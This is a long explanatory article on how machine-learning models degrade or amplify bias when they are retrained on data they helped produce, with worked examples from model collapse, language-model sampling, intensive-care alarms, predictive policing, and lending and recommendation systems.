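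*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extends the limit from linear regression to a wide family of statistical models, including logistic regression. If the data from every round is kept, the model stays at least as accurate as one trained on about 61 per cent of the original real data, however many rounds are run. If each round discards the old data, that share falls to 1/G after G rounds. The proof assumes large samples and inputs that don't depend on the model. It also assumes that the true distribution belongs to the family of models being fitted, which rules out one source of bias.

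A developer may not have enough compute to train on an ever-growing dataset. Dey and Donoho simulated a method that uses less compute by keeping all the data but training each model on a random sample of fixed size. Over 100 rounds the error seemed to level off, at a higher value than when each model trained on all the data, but they couldn't tell whether it would keep rising slowly.

These limits concern the average over runs, and individual runs can go badly even when the average is safe. For linear regression, *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that the error grows without limit with probability 1 when each model learns only from its predecessor's output, and that keeping all earlier data prevents this with probability 1.

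### Does keeping the data prevent collapse or only delay it?

*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) notes that some researchers think accumulating data only delays collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues trace much of this dispute to definitions. In a 2023 experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, a face generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They counted any increase as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same curve that the model had avoided collapse, because the error stopped growing. Accumulating data therefore stops the drift but doesn't reverse the increase in error that has already occurred.

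Keeping the old data can't undo that harm because they contain no new information about the truth. If the first 100 tosses gave 53 heads, simulated tosses can't reveal that the real probability is 0.5. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) proves more generally that without fresh real data, no later model can be expected to improve on the first fit, even if all the earlier data are kept. The loss still fell from 1.82 to 1.74 in the GPT-2 experiment, probably because the first model hadn't learned all it could from its data. It went through the stories only once, and later models trained for longer because their datasets were larger.

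Keeping old data while adding fresh real data can remove the error entirely. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) study a normal distribution fitted to a growing pool of data. Each new batch mixes real values with the current model's output, and the training procedure has no information about which are which. They multiply the real share of each new batch by the batch's share of the whole pool, and prove that the estimate converges to the truth if and only if these products sum to infinity over all rounds.

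With batches of equal size, the newest batch makes up roughly 1/t of the pool in round t. If 10 per cent of every batch is real, the sum is about 0.1 × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …), which grows without limit, so the error eventually vanishes. The error still vanishes if the real share falls towards zero as slowly as 1/ln t, but not if it falls as fast as 1/√t.

When less than half of each batch is synthetic, the error shrinks at the same rate as with real data alone, apart from a constant factor. Above half, it shrinks more slowly. Halving the mean squared error takes 32 times as much data when 90 per cent of each batch is synthetic, and about 10¹⁵ times as much at 99 per cent. A guarantee that the error will eventually shrink has no practical value at 99 per cent, and a developer would do better to find the real data and discard the rest. In simulations by Turgeman and Tirer, with a million values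 in the pool and 90 to 95 per cent of each batch synthetic, perfect detection of the synthetic values helped about as much as having a thousand times as much data.

They also trained a diffusion model repeatedly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. When every batch included some real images, each later model was better than the first. Without real images, no later model improved on the first, but the error stayed bounded. Contrary to the theory, the improvement stopped after a while when synthetic images made up a large share of each batch. Turgeman and Tirer suggest that their simple model and training method may be responsible.

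Another exception comes from an experiment by Martínez and colleagues, which Gerstgrasser and colleagues discuss. Image models deteriorated even though old data stayed in the dataset, but apparently only when each round added twice as much synthetic data as the dataset already held. Sampling error is an unlikely cause because the batches grow so quickly. In the coin example, all the later rounds together would add only a third of the first estimate's variance. But each new batch would make up two-thirds of the data, so two-thirds of any bias it added would pass to the next model, regardless of the batch's size.

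## How does systematic error grow when a model learns from its own predictions?

Unlike random error, whose direction varies between runs, a bias pushes the model in the same direction every round, so it can move the model away from the truth even with unlimited data.

Suppose a language model learns that writers choose "start" 55 per cent of the time and "begin" the rest of the time. A developer generates text from it at a temperature of 0.8 and trains the next model on that text. A temperature T raises each word's probability to the power 1/T, here 1.25, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The generated text therefore uses "start" 56.2 per cent of the time. The next model learns that share and, at the same temperature, writes "start" 57.8 per cent of the time. The share reaches 87 per cent after 10 rounds and 99.7 per cent after 15.

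Generating more text per round doesn't reduce the systematic error. In 100 uses of the two words, the share of "start" typically differs from 56.2 per cent by about 5 points, and in a million uses by about 0.05 points. The larger sample only brings the next model closer to 56.2 per cent, which is the wrong number. Adding human text limits the error. If people write half of each round's text, "start" levels off at 56.6 per cent of the training data and 58.2 per cent of the model's output.

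### Other biases that return every round

Choosing the most likely label is the extreme case of low temperature. It removes all the variety in one step, as when the model labelled every case "positive" although only 60 per cent were.

Many training procedures also regularize the model by pulling its estimates towards an average, so that it doesn't fit noise. Suppose this removes a tenth of the gap between each estimate and the average, and one group's true default rate is 10 percentage points above average. The first model estimates a gap of 9 points. If each later model is trained on the previous one's predictions, the second estimates 8.1 points and the tenth about 3.5.

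*Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) analyses this loop for a broad class of regression models, keeping the inputs fixed and replacing the labels with the model's predictions. Each round multiplies each component of the learned pattern by d/(d + c), where d is the component's strength in the data and c is the strength of the regularization. With c fixed at 1, a component with d = 9 keeps 90 per cent of its size per round, and one with d = 1 keeps half. After five rounds, 59 per cent of the first and 3 per cent of the second remain. Weak components often contain a lot of noise, so shrinking them for a few rounds can improve predictions. Further rounds remove real patterns too, and eventually the model predicts the same value for every input.

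True labels limit the damage here too. *Even your Teacher Needs Guidance* (2021) studies training on a weighted average of the original labels and the last model's predictions. With equal weights, the 10-point gap in the example would settle at about 8.2 points instead of vanishing. *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (2026) proves that repeated rounds need not increase the expected error in ridge regression. This result requires the developer to combine the current model with one refitted to its predictions, using the best possible weight in each round.

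A model that is too simple for its task also has a bias, but that bias doesn't always compound, as with the bell curve fitted to incomes. It does compound when the developer combines a simple model with best-guess labels. If the model can't tell two kinds of case apart, it gives both the label that is more common overall, and the next dataset contains even more of that label.

### A limit on the growth

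*Data Feedback Loops*, by Rohan Taori and Tatsunori Hashimoto, gives a general limit for such errors. In its setup, a developer starts with human-labelled examples. Each round, the developer adds m new examples labelled by people and k labelled by the current model to the existing data, then trains a new model from scratch on all of it. Taori and Hashimoto track a statistic φ of the labels, such as the share of pictures labelled "female".

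Their condition concerns how closely a model's outputs match its training data. They called it "consistent calibration" in 2022 and "uniform faithfulness" in the 2023 version. A training procedure meets it with error δ if

|E[φ(x, y)] − E[φ(x, f(x))]| ≤ δ,

where x is an input, y its label in the training data, and f(x) the label from a model trained on that data. The averages run over many training sets, and the inequality must hold for every way of labelling the same inputs. The condition says nothing about the truth: a model that faithfully copies wrong labels meets it.

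Under this condition, and if δ doesn't rise as the dataset grows, the average error in φ never exceeds

((m + k)/m) × δ.

This limit has the form b/(1 − g) from the error recursion, with δ in place of b. The gain g is the share of new labels that the model writes, k/(m + k), so 1 − g is m/(m + k). The limit is 5δ if the model writes 80 per cent of the new labels and 2δ if it writes half.

Because the procedure keeps old data, the error approaches this limit more slowly than in the recursion. If the dataset has n examples after the latest round, then

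next error in the data ≤ (1 − m/n) × current error in the data + (k/n) × δ.

As n grows, each round removes less of the old error and adds less new error. The two effects balance when the data's error is kδ/m, and the model adds another δ. Suppose the dataset starts with 50,000 examples and grows by 5,000 a round, with the model labelling 80 per cent of the new ones. After 90 rounds, the inequality limits the model's error to about 2.5δ, half of the eventual 5δ.

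The same inequality shows why keeping old data keeps random drift bounded but only slows the growth of a constant bias. Without new human labels, m is zero, and a constant bias adds kδ/n every round. These additions shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. The variances of random errors shrink faster, so their sum stays bounded, as in the coin example.

Because δ must hold for every labelling, measuring it only on the first model can make the limit too low. In the "start" and "begin" example, the first model's output is about 1.2 points too high. Doubling that gives a limit of about 2.5 points, but with half human text the output settles 3.2 points too high. This is still within the guaranteed limit, which is 10 points because the distortion depends on the current share, and at 80 per cent a temperature of 0.8 adds about 5 points. Taori and Hashimoto estimate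 δ from the first model alone, and acknowledge that this estimate can be too low.

### Experiments with images and text

Taori and Hashimoto's first experiment used CIFAR-5m, a large set of small synthetic pictures, half of which showed dogs. Over 90 rounds, the share of pictures that the classifier labelled "dog" rose by 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80 per cent of new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Both rises were well within the limit. Accuracy also improved, by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively, because the dataset grew tenfold. When they instead trained each model on a random sample of the original size, the share labelled "dog" rose more. More data reduces this kind of bias, which comes partly from having too little data to tell the pictures apart.

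They also cut training short, so the classifier fitted its data poorly. It was less accurate and labelled too many pictures "dog". When people supplied half of the new labels, this error shrank over time, perhaps because larger datasets also meant more training steps.

The second experiment used imSitu, a set of photographs labelled with an activity and the people and objects involved. In activities where 60 to 80 per cent of the people were women, the average was 70 per cent, but the first model labelled 90 per cent of people as female. After 16 rounds, that figure was 97 per cent when the model supplied 80 per cent of the labels and 95 per cent when it supplied half. For activities where women were 31 per cent of the people, the share labelled female fell below 10 per cent. The loop exaggerated both stereotypes, although for the mostly female activities, 20 of the final 25 to 27 points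 of error were already present in the first model. With a δ of 20 points, even the 2δ limit would allow a figure above 100 per cent, so it doesn't limit how far the female share could rise.

In the third experiment, Taori and Hashimoto fine-tuned GPT-2 to complete sentences from the web, some of them toxic. Training started with 20,000 human examples, and each round added 1,000 from people and 4,000 from the model. They compared beam search, which looks for the most probable text, with nucleus sampling, which draws each word at random from the most likely words that together have 90 per cent of the probability. They measured how often a separate classifier rated the output toxic, and counted the quotation marks in it as a sign of repetition.

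| | Human text | Nucleus sampling, first and last model | Beam search, first and last model | Beam search with overfitting, first and last model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic continuations | 23% | 14.5% → 14.5% | 14.5% → 11.5% | about 19% → 17% |
| Quotation marks per continuation | 0.1 | 0.4 → 0.6 | 2.5 → 5.7 | 0.5 → 0.8 |

With beam search, the number of quotation marks exceeded the round-by-round limit, which was about 4.8 by the thirteenth round with δ estimated from the first model. Beam search also made the text less toxic, so a growing systematic error isn't always harmful, though nobody had chosen its direction here.

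### Why samplers are more stable than best guesses

As the 60/40 example showed, a model's labels keep the proportions it has learned if it samples them, but not if it always gives its best guess. Best guesses also magnify small errors. Suppose a model puts the probability of "nurse" at 51 per cent when it is really 49. If the model samples, the share of "nurse" labels will be about 2 points too high, and human labels can dilute the error. If it gives its best guess, every label will be "nurse", whereas a model with the correct probability would never choose "nurse".

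Some classifiers behave like samplers even though they always give their best guess. One example is a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training example. If two-thirds of the training pictures in a group of indistinguishable pictures are labelled "nurse", about two-thirds of new pictures from that group will be closest to one of those and get the same label. Earlier research found similar behaviour in neural networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, which may explain why the dog classifier was so stable.

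Taori and Hashimoto used this idea to stabilize beam search. They fine-tuned GPT-2 for five times as many steps, until it overfitted, meaning that it matched its training text closely but predicted new text badly. Quotation marks then barely increased, as the last column of the table shows. However, the model wrote less coherently and copied more, with 25 per cent of its five-token sequences appearing in the training data, up from 11 per cent. Sampling fixed the problem with less copying in this experiment (2 per cent), although it also made the text less coherent.

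### False alarms in intensive care

Adam and colleagues studied a loop in which labels are wrong in only one direction. A model wrongly predicts that an intensive-care patient will die. The clinician believes it and only eases the patient's symptoms (palliative care) instead of giving treatment that would have saved them. The patient dies, so the prediction looks correct in the records, but the label is wrong as evidence of what treatment would have achieved. Wrongly predicting survival causes no such error in this scenario, because the patient receives treatment, dies anyway and is recorded correctly.

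The researchers simulated this with 31,269 records from 1996 to 2019 in MIMIC-IV, a database from a Boston hospital. About 10 per cent of the records ended in death. A program switched a record's label from "survived" to "died" whenever a simulated clinician accepted a false alarm, so no real patient's care changed. After each update, the program reset the model's alarm threshold to produce a chosen false positive rate (the share of survivors it wrongly flags), such as 20 per cent, in the recorded data. The rate still kept rising on unaltered test data.

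A simplified calculation shows why. Take 900 patients who would survive with treatment. The first model flags 20 per cent of them, or 180, and clinicians accept every alarm. The records now show only 720 survivors. To flag 20 per cent of those, the developer lowers the threshold until it catches another 144. If the model still ranks patients in the same order, it will flag 324 of the next 900 such patients, or 36 per cent. The following update brings the rate to 49 per cent. In general,

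next rate = 20% + 0.8 × current rate.

The gain is only 0.8, but the rate approaches 20/(1 − 0.8), or 100 per cent. An error can therefore rise steadily even with a moderate gain below 1, if every round adds a large new error.

The simulation partly supports the assumption about ranking. The AUC, a common measure of ranking, is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who dies than to a random survivor. With logistic regression, the AUC stayed stable while false alarms multiplied, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would miss the problem.

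False alarms rose fastest when each update used only the newest records and slowest when the developer kept the original data. On simple artificial data, performance fell and then recovered as correct labels accumulated, so the decline isn't inevitable.

### How far clinicians trust the model

If clinicians accept only some false alarms, fewer wrong labels reach the next model. In the simplified calculation, the gain becomes 0.8 times the share they accept, assuming they judge the other cases correctly.

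| False alarms that clinicians accept | Long-run false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33% |
| 70% | 45% |
| 90% | 71% |
| 100% | 100% |

In this calculation, rejecting one false alarm in ten makes a large difference. Adam and colleagues likewise found that constant trust levels of 50 to 90 per cent slowed the rise on MIMIC-IV. The clinicians' own rate of false alarms mattered much less than the model's.

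Another version of the simulation let trust fall as the model's errors became visible. In each round, the simulated clinicians' trust was 1 minus the model's false positive rate on the original, uncorrupted data. This slowed the loop for an XGBoost model but not for a random forest. The random forest's threshold rose quickly, so it raised fewer false alarms on the original data even as it got worse on new patients, and the clinicians trusted it more.

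Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, compared two ways of halving the number of wrong labels. In the first, the model flagged 20 per cent of survivors and clinicians rejected half of these false alarms at random. In the second, a stricter threshold flagged 10 per cent and clinicians accepted all the false alarms. The model with random checks deteriorated considerably less. A stricter threshold removes only borderline false alarms, while random checks also catch some of the model's most confident mistakes.

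### Discarding suspect labels

If wrong labels drive the loop, a developer could try to remove them before retraining. The most effective method in the 2020 study was to discard every new patient whom the model had predicted would die. This performed almost as well as an ideal method that removed all the wrong labels and no others. Discarding a random selection of recorded deaths worked nearly as well. Discarding the deaths that the model had predicted least confidently did worse than random selection.

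Crude methods may work well here because false alarms are so common. Of 1,000 patients, about 100 die and 900 survive. If the model flags 20 per cent of the survivors and clinicians accept every alarm, the records will wrongly list 180 survivors as dead, which is more than the number of patients who died. But discarding the predicted deaths also improved the AUC when there was no feedback loop, so part of that method's success may be specific to this dataset.

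The 2022 study tested how well three methods could find the wrong labels. One used the model's confidence, and the other two measured whether leaving out an example improved the model. On data about people's incomes, all three found randomly placed wrong labels better than chance, but had more trouble with labels that the loop had corrupted. On a smaller credit dataset, none beat chance on the corrupted labels. The loop's wrong labels are hard to spot because the model made them systematically. It gave similar patients the same wrong label, so no single record stands out.

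Results for text were mixed too. Taori and Hashimoto found that discarding the least confident 5 or 10 per cent of new examples did little. Discarding 20 per cent or more almost eliminated the excess quotation marks, but toxicity still drifted about as far from the human level. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci (2025) studied retraining after a real clinical deployment and suggested only that removing potentially affected outcomes "may help".

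### Are bias and variance both needed?

Either systematic or random error alone can make a model's predictions drift in a feedback loop. With unlimited text and no random error, a temperature of 0.8 still raises "start" from 55 per cent to nearly 100. As the repeated coin tosses showed, an unbiased estimate can drift to 0 or 1 through random error alone.

When both are present and the gain is constant and below 1, the long-run expected squared error is their sum:

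(b/(1 − g))² + v/(1 − g²).

As the gain approaches 1, the bias term grows much faster than the random error term. Suppose each round adds a random error of typically 1 point and a bias of 0.1 points. At a gain of 0.9, the bias contributes 1 to the mean squared error and the random error contributes 5.3. At 0.99, the bias contributes 100 and the random error 50. A developer looking at a single round would hardly notice a bias this small. Using 100 times as much data per round would cut the random error's contribution by a factor of 100 but might leave the bias's contribution unchanged.

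Sampling error and bias can also interact, with chance determining the direction of the drift and bias causing most of its growth. If writers use "start" and "begin" equally often, a low temperature preserves the even split, and a model with unlimited data stays at 50 per cent. But if a small sample happens to contain 53 per cent "start", the low temperature pushes the share further from 50 in the next round. Near an even split, a temperature of 0.8 multiplies any deviation by about 1.25 per round.

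A model's flexibility affects both kinds of error. In their 2022 study, Adam and colleagues compared logistic regression with neural networks of up to four hidden layers. The deepest network eventually performed best without feedback. With feedback, a false positive rate of 20 per cent and every prediction accepted, it deteriorated much faster than logistic regression because it could fit the wrong labels. Flexibility made no clear difference at a rate of 10 per cent. They therefore recommend simpler or more strongly regularized models where feedback loops are a risk.

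This seems to contradict the GPT-2 experiment, where overfitting made the loop more stable. A likely explanation is that a closer fit lowers b but raises g. With beam search, the main problem was the distortion the model added, and the overfitted GPT-2 added less of it. In the hospital simulation, accepted false alarms corrupted the data however closely the model fit, and a flexible model reproduced them more exactly.

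A developer may not know in advance which effect will be larger. Adam and colleagues suggest simulating several updates before launch and choosing the model and threshold with the best average performance across them. On MIMIC-IV, the threshold with the best initial score flagged 19 per cent of survivors. A stricter threshold flagged 9 per cent and scored slightly worse at first, but the models that used it ranked patients better on average after 2002.

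## What if the model decides which data are collected?

If a bank sees repayment only on the loans it approves, its model determines which labels exist. Researchers call these selective labels. They are all true, unlike the false labels that entered the records in the hospital simulation. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a court detains a defendant before trial, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other examples from medical testing, hiring, financial auditing and content moderation.

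Predictive policing is the best-known case. Software forecasts where crimes will happen from past crime records, police patrol those places, and the crimes they find there are added to the records. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated this process for Oakland, California, by applying the published algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial system, to police records of drug crimes. *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), Lum's summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, reports that the algorithm would have sent patrols almost entirely to lower-income, minority neighbourhoods. Estimates based on health surveys suggested that drug use was much more widespread.

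In a column for the American Mathematical Society, Whitcher reports that some neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city, and that the algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar. This disparity came from the historical records and needed no feedback loop. To test for a loop, Lum and Isaac added a 20 per cent chance that police would discover extra crimes in a targeted place (Isaac 2018, *Human in the Loop*). The algorithm then estimated an increasingly high probability that crime was concentrated in the places it had already targeted.

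### An urn model of patrols

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues explain this result mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018). In their model, one officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each crime record from A and a black ball for each from B. Every day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the patrol finds a crime, the officer adds another ball of that colour. Crimes in the other area add no balls that day. The aim is to give each area a share of patrols equal to its share of crime.

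Suppose a patrol finds a crime 10 per cent of the time in A and 11 per cent of the time in B, and these are the true crime rates. B then has 11/21 of the crime, or 52.4 per cent, and should get that share of patrols. Even if the urn starts with exactly this share of black balls, it doesn't stay there. B's higher crime rate counts twice, because B gets more patrols and each patrol there is more likely to find a crime. On average, 54.8 per cent of the new balls are therefore black.

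If x is B's share of the balls, its expected share of new balls is

11x / (11x + 10(1 − x)).

This is greater than x for every x between 0 and 1, so B's share tends to rise until it reaches 100 per cent. Ensign and colleagues prove that the area with the higher crime rate ends up with all the patrols, however small the difference. This happens even if the model starts out accurate, because the learning rule counts records without allowing for the number of patrols that produced them. In the equation for e, this rule adds a new bias in every round.

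The proof describes the very long run. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, B's share would take almost 800 years of daily patrols to reach two-thirds, ignoring chance. With crime rates of 10 and 20 per cent and the same start, B would have 90 per cent of the balls after about 13 years, although its correct share would be 67 per cent. Forgetting old records can make B's share grow faster, because new records then make up more of the urn.

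### When chance decides the split

If the two areas have the same crime rate, B's expected share of new balls equals its current share. The gain is 1, as it was for the repeated coin tosses, so the split has no tendency to return to half. Each new ball changes the split less as the urn fills, and the split eventually settles at a random value. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. If it starts with ten of each, the final share typically differs from 50 per cent by about 11 percentage points.

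The starting records also have a permanent effect. If the urn begins with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, the final split will average 60 to 40 over many runs, even though the areas are identical. A system that discards old records would do even worse. Its random steps wouldn't shrink, so one area would eventually get every patrol by chance.

PredPol's algorithm can produce a similar effect. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation by Chapman and colleagues in which crimes occurred uniformly at random. Police went to the ten areas with the highest predicted crime, and clearer hot spots formed within 48 days. No hot spots appeared when the feedback was removed.

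### Crimes that residents report

Police also hear about crimes from residents. In the urn model, these reports arrive from both areas every day, wherever the officer goes, so they act as fresh data. Suppose they match the true crime rates and count as much as the officer's own discoveries. If the crime rates are equal, two-thirds of all records are then reports, and only a third of any error in the split of patrols carries over into the new records. With rates of 10 and 11 per cent, B's long-run share of patrols in the model is 53.6 per cent, close to the correct 52.4 per cent. With discoveries alone, it would be 100 per cent.

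*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* used Lum and Isaac's Oakland data to compare the area with the most recorded drug incidents with the area in second place, and then with a randomly chosen area. The urn started with one ball for each past incident, which gave the three areas 609, 379 and 7 balls. The estimated numbers of daily drug-use incidents were much closer together, at 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36. Each ball had a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each day, to imitate a system with limited memory. The researchers ran each simulation 1,000 times for 1,000 days.

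| Records that enter the urn | Top area's share of patrols against the second area | Against the random area |
|---|---|---|
| Correct share, based on estimated drug use | 56.7% | 61.0% |
| Only crimes that officers discover | Tends to 100% | Tends to 100% |
| Discovered and reported crimes, with equal weight | About 60% | About 66% |
| Either kind of data, after correction | Close to 56.7% | Close to 61.0% |

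The figures of 60 and 66 per cent come from putting the Oakland rates into the model's formula. PredPol's own algorithm behaved less regularly than the urn. Over 300 simulated years, its split of patrols varied widely from run to run and didn't settle at the correct share. It remained vulnerable even when many crimes were reported.

Victims' reports help less if people in some areas rarely call the police. In a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, described by Semsar and colleagues, models trained on these reports predicted too few hot spots in districts with low reporting rates.

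Semsar and colleagues also ran their own simulation of 300 days in Baltimore, using real crime records. They tried eight combinations of crime type, number of officers and level of reporting. Under PredPol, patrols became more unequally distributed among neighbourhoods in all eight. The gap between Black and White neighbourhoods did not always grow, partly because the locations of crimes changed during the year. Patrols usually shifted towards White neighbourhoods when the simulation used records of all crimes, and focused more on Black neighbourhoods when it used only aggravated assaults.

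Extra patrols also have less effect in their simulation than in the urn model. Two officers in a neighbourhood detect 75 per cent of its crimes and four detect 94 per cent, so doubling the patrols doesn't double the recorded crimes. Evidence from actual policing is limited. They describe a randomized trial in Los Angeles that found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when analysts chose the hot spots and days when the algorithm did. The trial didn't examine how patrols became concentrated over long use of the algorithm.

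### Weighting records by the chance of a patrol

The correction in the Oakland table undoes the double counting. If police patrol area A 90 per cent of the time and an identical area B 10 per cent of the time, they should expect nine times as many records from A. The corrected system therefore discards each discovered crime with a probability equal to that area's chance of a patrol, dropping 90 per cent of the records from A and 10 per cent of those from B.

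Suppose both areas have a crime rate of 10 per cent and the officer makes 1,000 patrols. The 900 patrols in A find about 90 crimes, and the 100 in B find about 10. After the filter, about nine records remain from each area. Another way to make the areas equal is to keep every record and divide each area's count by the chance that a patrol goes there, which gives 90/0.9 = 100 for A and 10/0.1 = 100 for B. Statisticians use this method, known as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, for surveys in which some people are more likely to be chosen than others.

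Ensign and colleagues apply the filter only to crimes that patrols discover, because patrols don't affect reported crimes in their model. The correction also worked for PredPol without changing its internal workings, although the predictions remained noisy. It assumes that officers find crimes at the true rate. It also requires every area to have some chance of a patrol, because weighting can't recover information about an area with no records.

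### How selection turns variance into bias

A police force could also correct for patrols by dividing the number of crimes found in each area by the number of patrols there. This average removes the double counting, but it can still be biased, because the number of patrols depends on what earlier patrols happened to find.

For example, suppose a small recommender system has two new films, A and B, and half of all viewers like each one. The system shows each film to one viewer, then shows a third viewer whichever film did better, with ties going to A. It estimates each film's popularity as the share of its viewers who liked it. The first two viewers produce four equally likely results.

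| First viewer of A | First viewer of B | Film for the third viewer | Average final estimate for A | Average final estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes it | Likes it | A | 75% | 100% |
| Likes it | Dislikes it | A | 75% | 0% |
| Dislikes it | Likes it | B | 0% | 75% |
| Dislikes it | Dislikes it | A | 25% | 0% |
| Average of the four | | | 43.75% | 43.75% |

Every rating is true, yet both estimates are 6.25 percentage points too low on average. If film A starts with a like, the third viewer always sees it, and its estimate falls from 100 to an average of 75 per cent. If A starts with a dislike, it is shown again only if B also starts with a dislike. The system therefore corrects overestimates more often than underestimates. If the developer had chosen the third viewer's film in advance, both estimates would average 50 per cent.

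Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that this happens under broad conditions. A better past average must never make an option less likely to be tried again. If there are more than two options, the results of an option that the system passes over must also not affect which of the others it chooses. Under these conditions, each option's average is too low in expectation, unless the number of times the system tries it doesn't depend on its results. Many standard algorithms meet these conditions, including some that deliberately try uncertain options.

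In one simulation, two options had true averages of 1.0 and 0.75, and individual results typically varied by 1 around those averages. A greedy algorithm, which always picks the option with the best average so far, gave estimates that were 0.29 too low after eight trials. After 1,000 trials they were still 0.2 too low, because the algorithm had stopped trying one of the options.

The option that looks best at any given moment can still be overrated. After the first two viewers, the leading film appears to be liked by 75 per cent of people on average, because films often take the lead through luck. Nie and colleagues reconcile the two results by noting that different options lead in different runs. Any particular option is therefore underrated on average over all runs, even though whichever one is leading tends to be overrated.

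### Loans and recommendations

Wei (2020) points out in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* that lending has the same structure as policing. The share of unseen outcomes can be large. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an online lender. Repayment is known only for the 53,367 loans that were issued, or 14 per cent of the applications.

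Suppose applicants of types A and B both default 10 per cent of the time, and a bank refuses any type whose estimated default rate is above 15 per cent. The bank has made 20 loans to each type. By chance, nobody of type A defaulted and four people of type B did, so the estimates are 0 and 20 per cent. Their average, 10 per cent, is correct. The bank now stops lending to type B and makes another 180 loans to type A, of which 18 default. Type A's estimate rises to 9 per cent while type B's stays at 20 per cent, so their average is now 14.5 per cent.

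Random errors that cancelled out at first have become a bias against applicants. A type with a true default rate of 10 per cent has about a 13 per cent chance of four or more defaults in 20 loans, so a bank that sorts applicants into many types will probably misjudge some types. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) likewise finds, in its own model, that a lender that never tests applicants below its threshold can end up with a threshold that is too high.

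Recommenders face this problem whenever a new item arrives, because an item that nobody sees gets no clicks. *Auctions Meet Bandits* (2025) describes an app store that gives new advertisers a fairly high initial quality score. This lets them win some advertising slots, so the store can replace its guess with real data. Of the new advertisers that started bidding in the first week of the data, 80 per cent had their advertisements shown at least 100 times within six months. An optimistic initial score protects against a bad first guess, but a later run of bad luck can still push an item out of view.

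### What accuracy protects

Suppose the police know the exact crime rates per patrol, 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B, and have so much past data that a few chance results barely change their estimates. They send every patrol to B. The new data match the estimate for B, and the estimate for A doesn't change because no new data come from there. Both estimates stay correct as long as the true rates stay the same. The claim that a perfectly accurate model can't start a loop holds here in the sense that no error grows, even though every new record comes from B.

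The data have still changed, which matters if crime rates later change. The police have no patrols in A, so they won't notice if its crime rate rises to 15 per cent. They will notice if B's rate falls to 8 per cent, and will then move to A. A system that always picks the option that looks best can therefore discover that its choice has got worse, but not that an alternative has got better. Similarly, a bank can learn that a type of borrower it approves has become riskier, but not that a type it refuses has become safer.

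The data also mislead anyone who uses them without knowing how the police collected them. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* explains that using PredPol to direct patrols makes crime data unrepresentative, even if they were representative at the start. A later model that counts records instead of dividing by patrols would estimate that A has no crime at all, even if the earlier model was perfectly accurate.

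### Why random choices help when random errors hurt

The usual remedy is exploration, which means deliberately trying options that the model doesn't currently rate best. An unlucky result lowers an option's estimate, which makes the system less likely to try that option again and correct the error. Exploration makes the system's actions more random, but because random trials happen whatever the estimate is, they can correct it.

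If a coin toss chose the film for the third viewer, the estimates for both films would average the correct 50 per cent. Tossing the coin only a tenth of the time would reduce the bias by a tenth, from 6.25 points to about 5.6. Occasional exploration helps mainly over longer periods. Nie and colleagues tested an algorithm that picks an option at random 10 per cent of the time and otherwise picks the leader. Its bias almost disappeared in long runs, while the greedy algorithm's remained.

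The bank in the earlier example could make 100 test loans to type B. About 10 would default, bringing the total to 14 defaults in 120 loans, or 11.7 per cent. That is below the bank's limit, so it would resume lending to type B. Exploration also reveals changes. If the police sent five of 100 daily patrols to A, after 60 days they would have found about 45 crimes there instead of the expected 30. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large.

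Random choices with known probabilities also make reweighting possible, because every option then has some chance of being tried. But reweighting adds variance. If the system tries an option 5 per cent of the time, each of its results counts 20 times. In simulations by Nie and colleagues with 8 to 40 trials, weighting by these probabilities removed the bias but made the mean squared error 2.4 to 4 times as large. Another method, which models the rule that chose each option, removed at least 82 per cent of the bias and reduced the mean squared error. It requires the analyst to know the rule and add some randomness to the choices.

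How much a system loses by exploring depends on how bad the rejected options really are. In a simulation of debt collection, *JUBILEE* (2026) found that exploring in 8 per cent of decisions lowered the system's score by about 0.5 per cent. But two-thirds of the borrowers Monedo approved at random were bad risks. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration* proposes limiting such losses with a lower bound, so that the bank tests applicants somewhat below its threshold but not the least promising ones. For insurers, *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) recommends choosing claims to investigate at random, with a higher chance for more suspicious ones. Investigating only the most suspicious claims can teach the model the wrong signs of fraud.

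Some systems explore without being designed to. In simulated lending, *Reinforcement Learning in Credit Scoring and Underwriting* (2022) found that algorithms designed to explore beat a greedy one when the pool of applicants stayed the same. The greedy algorithm improved when new applicants kept arriving, because the changing pool forced it to try different kinds of borrower.

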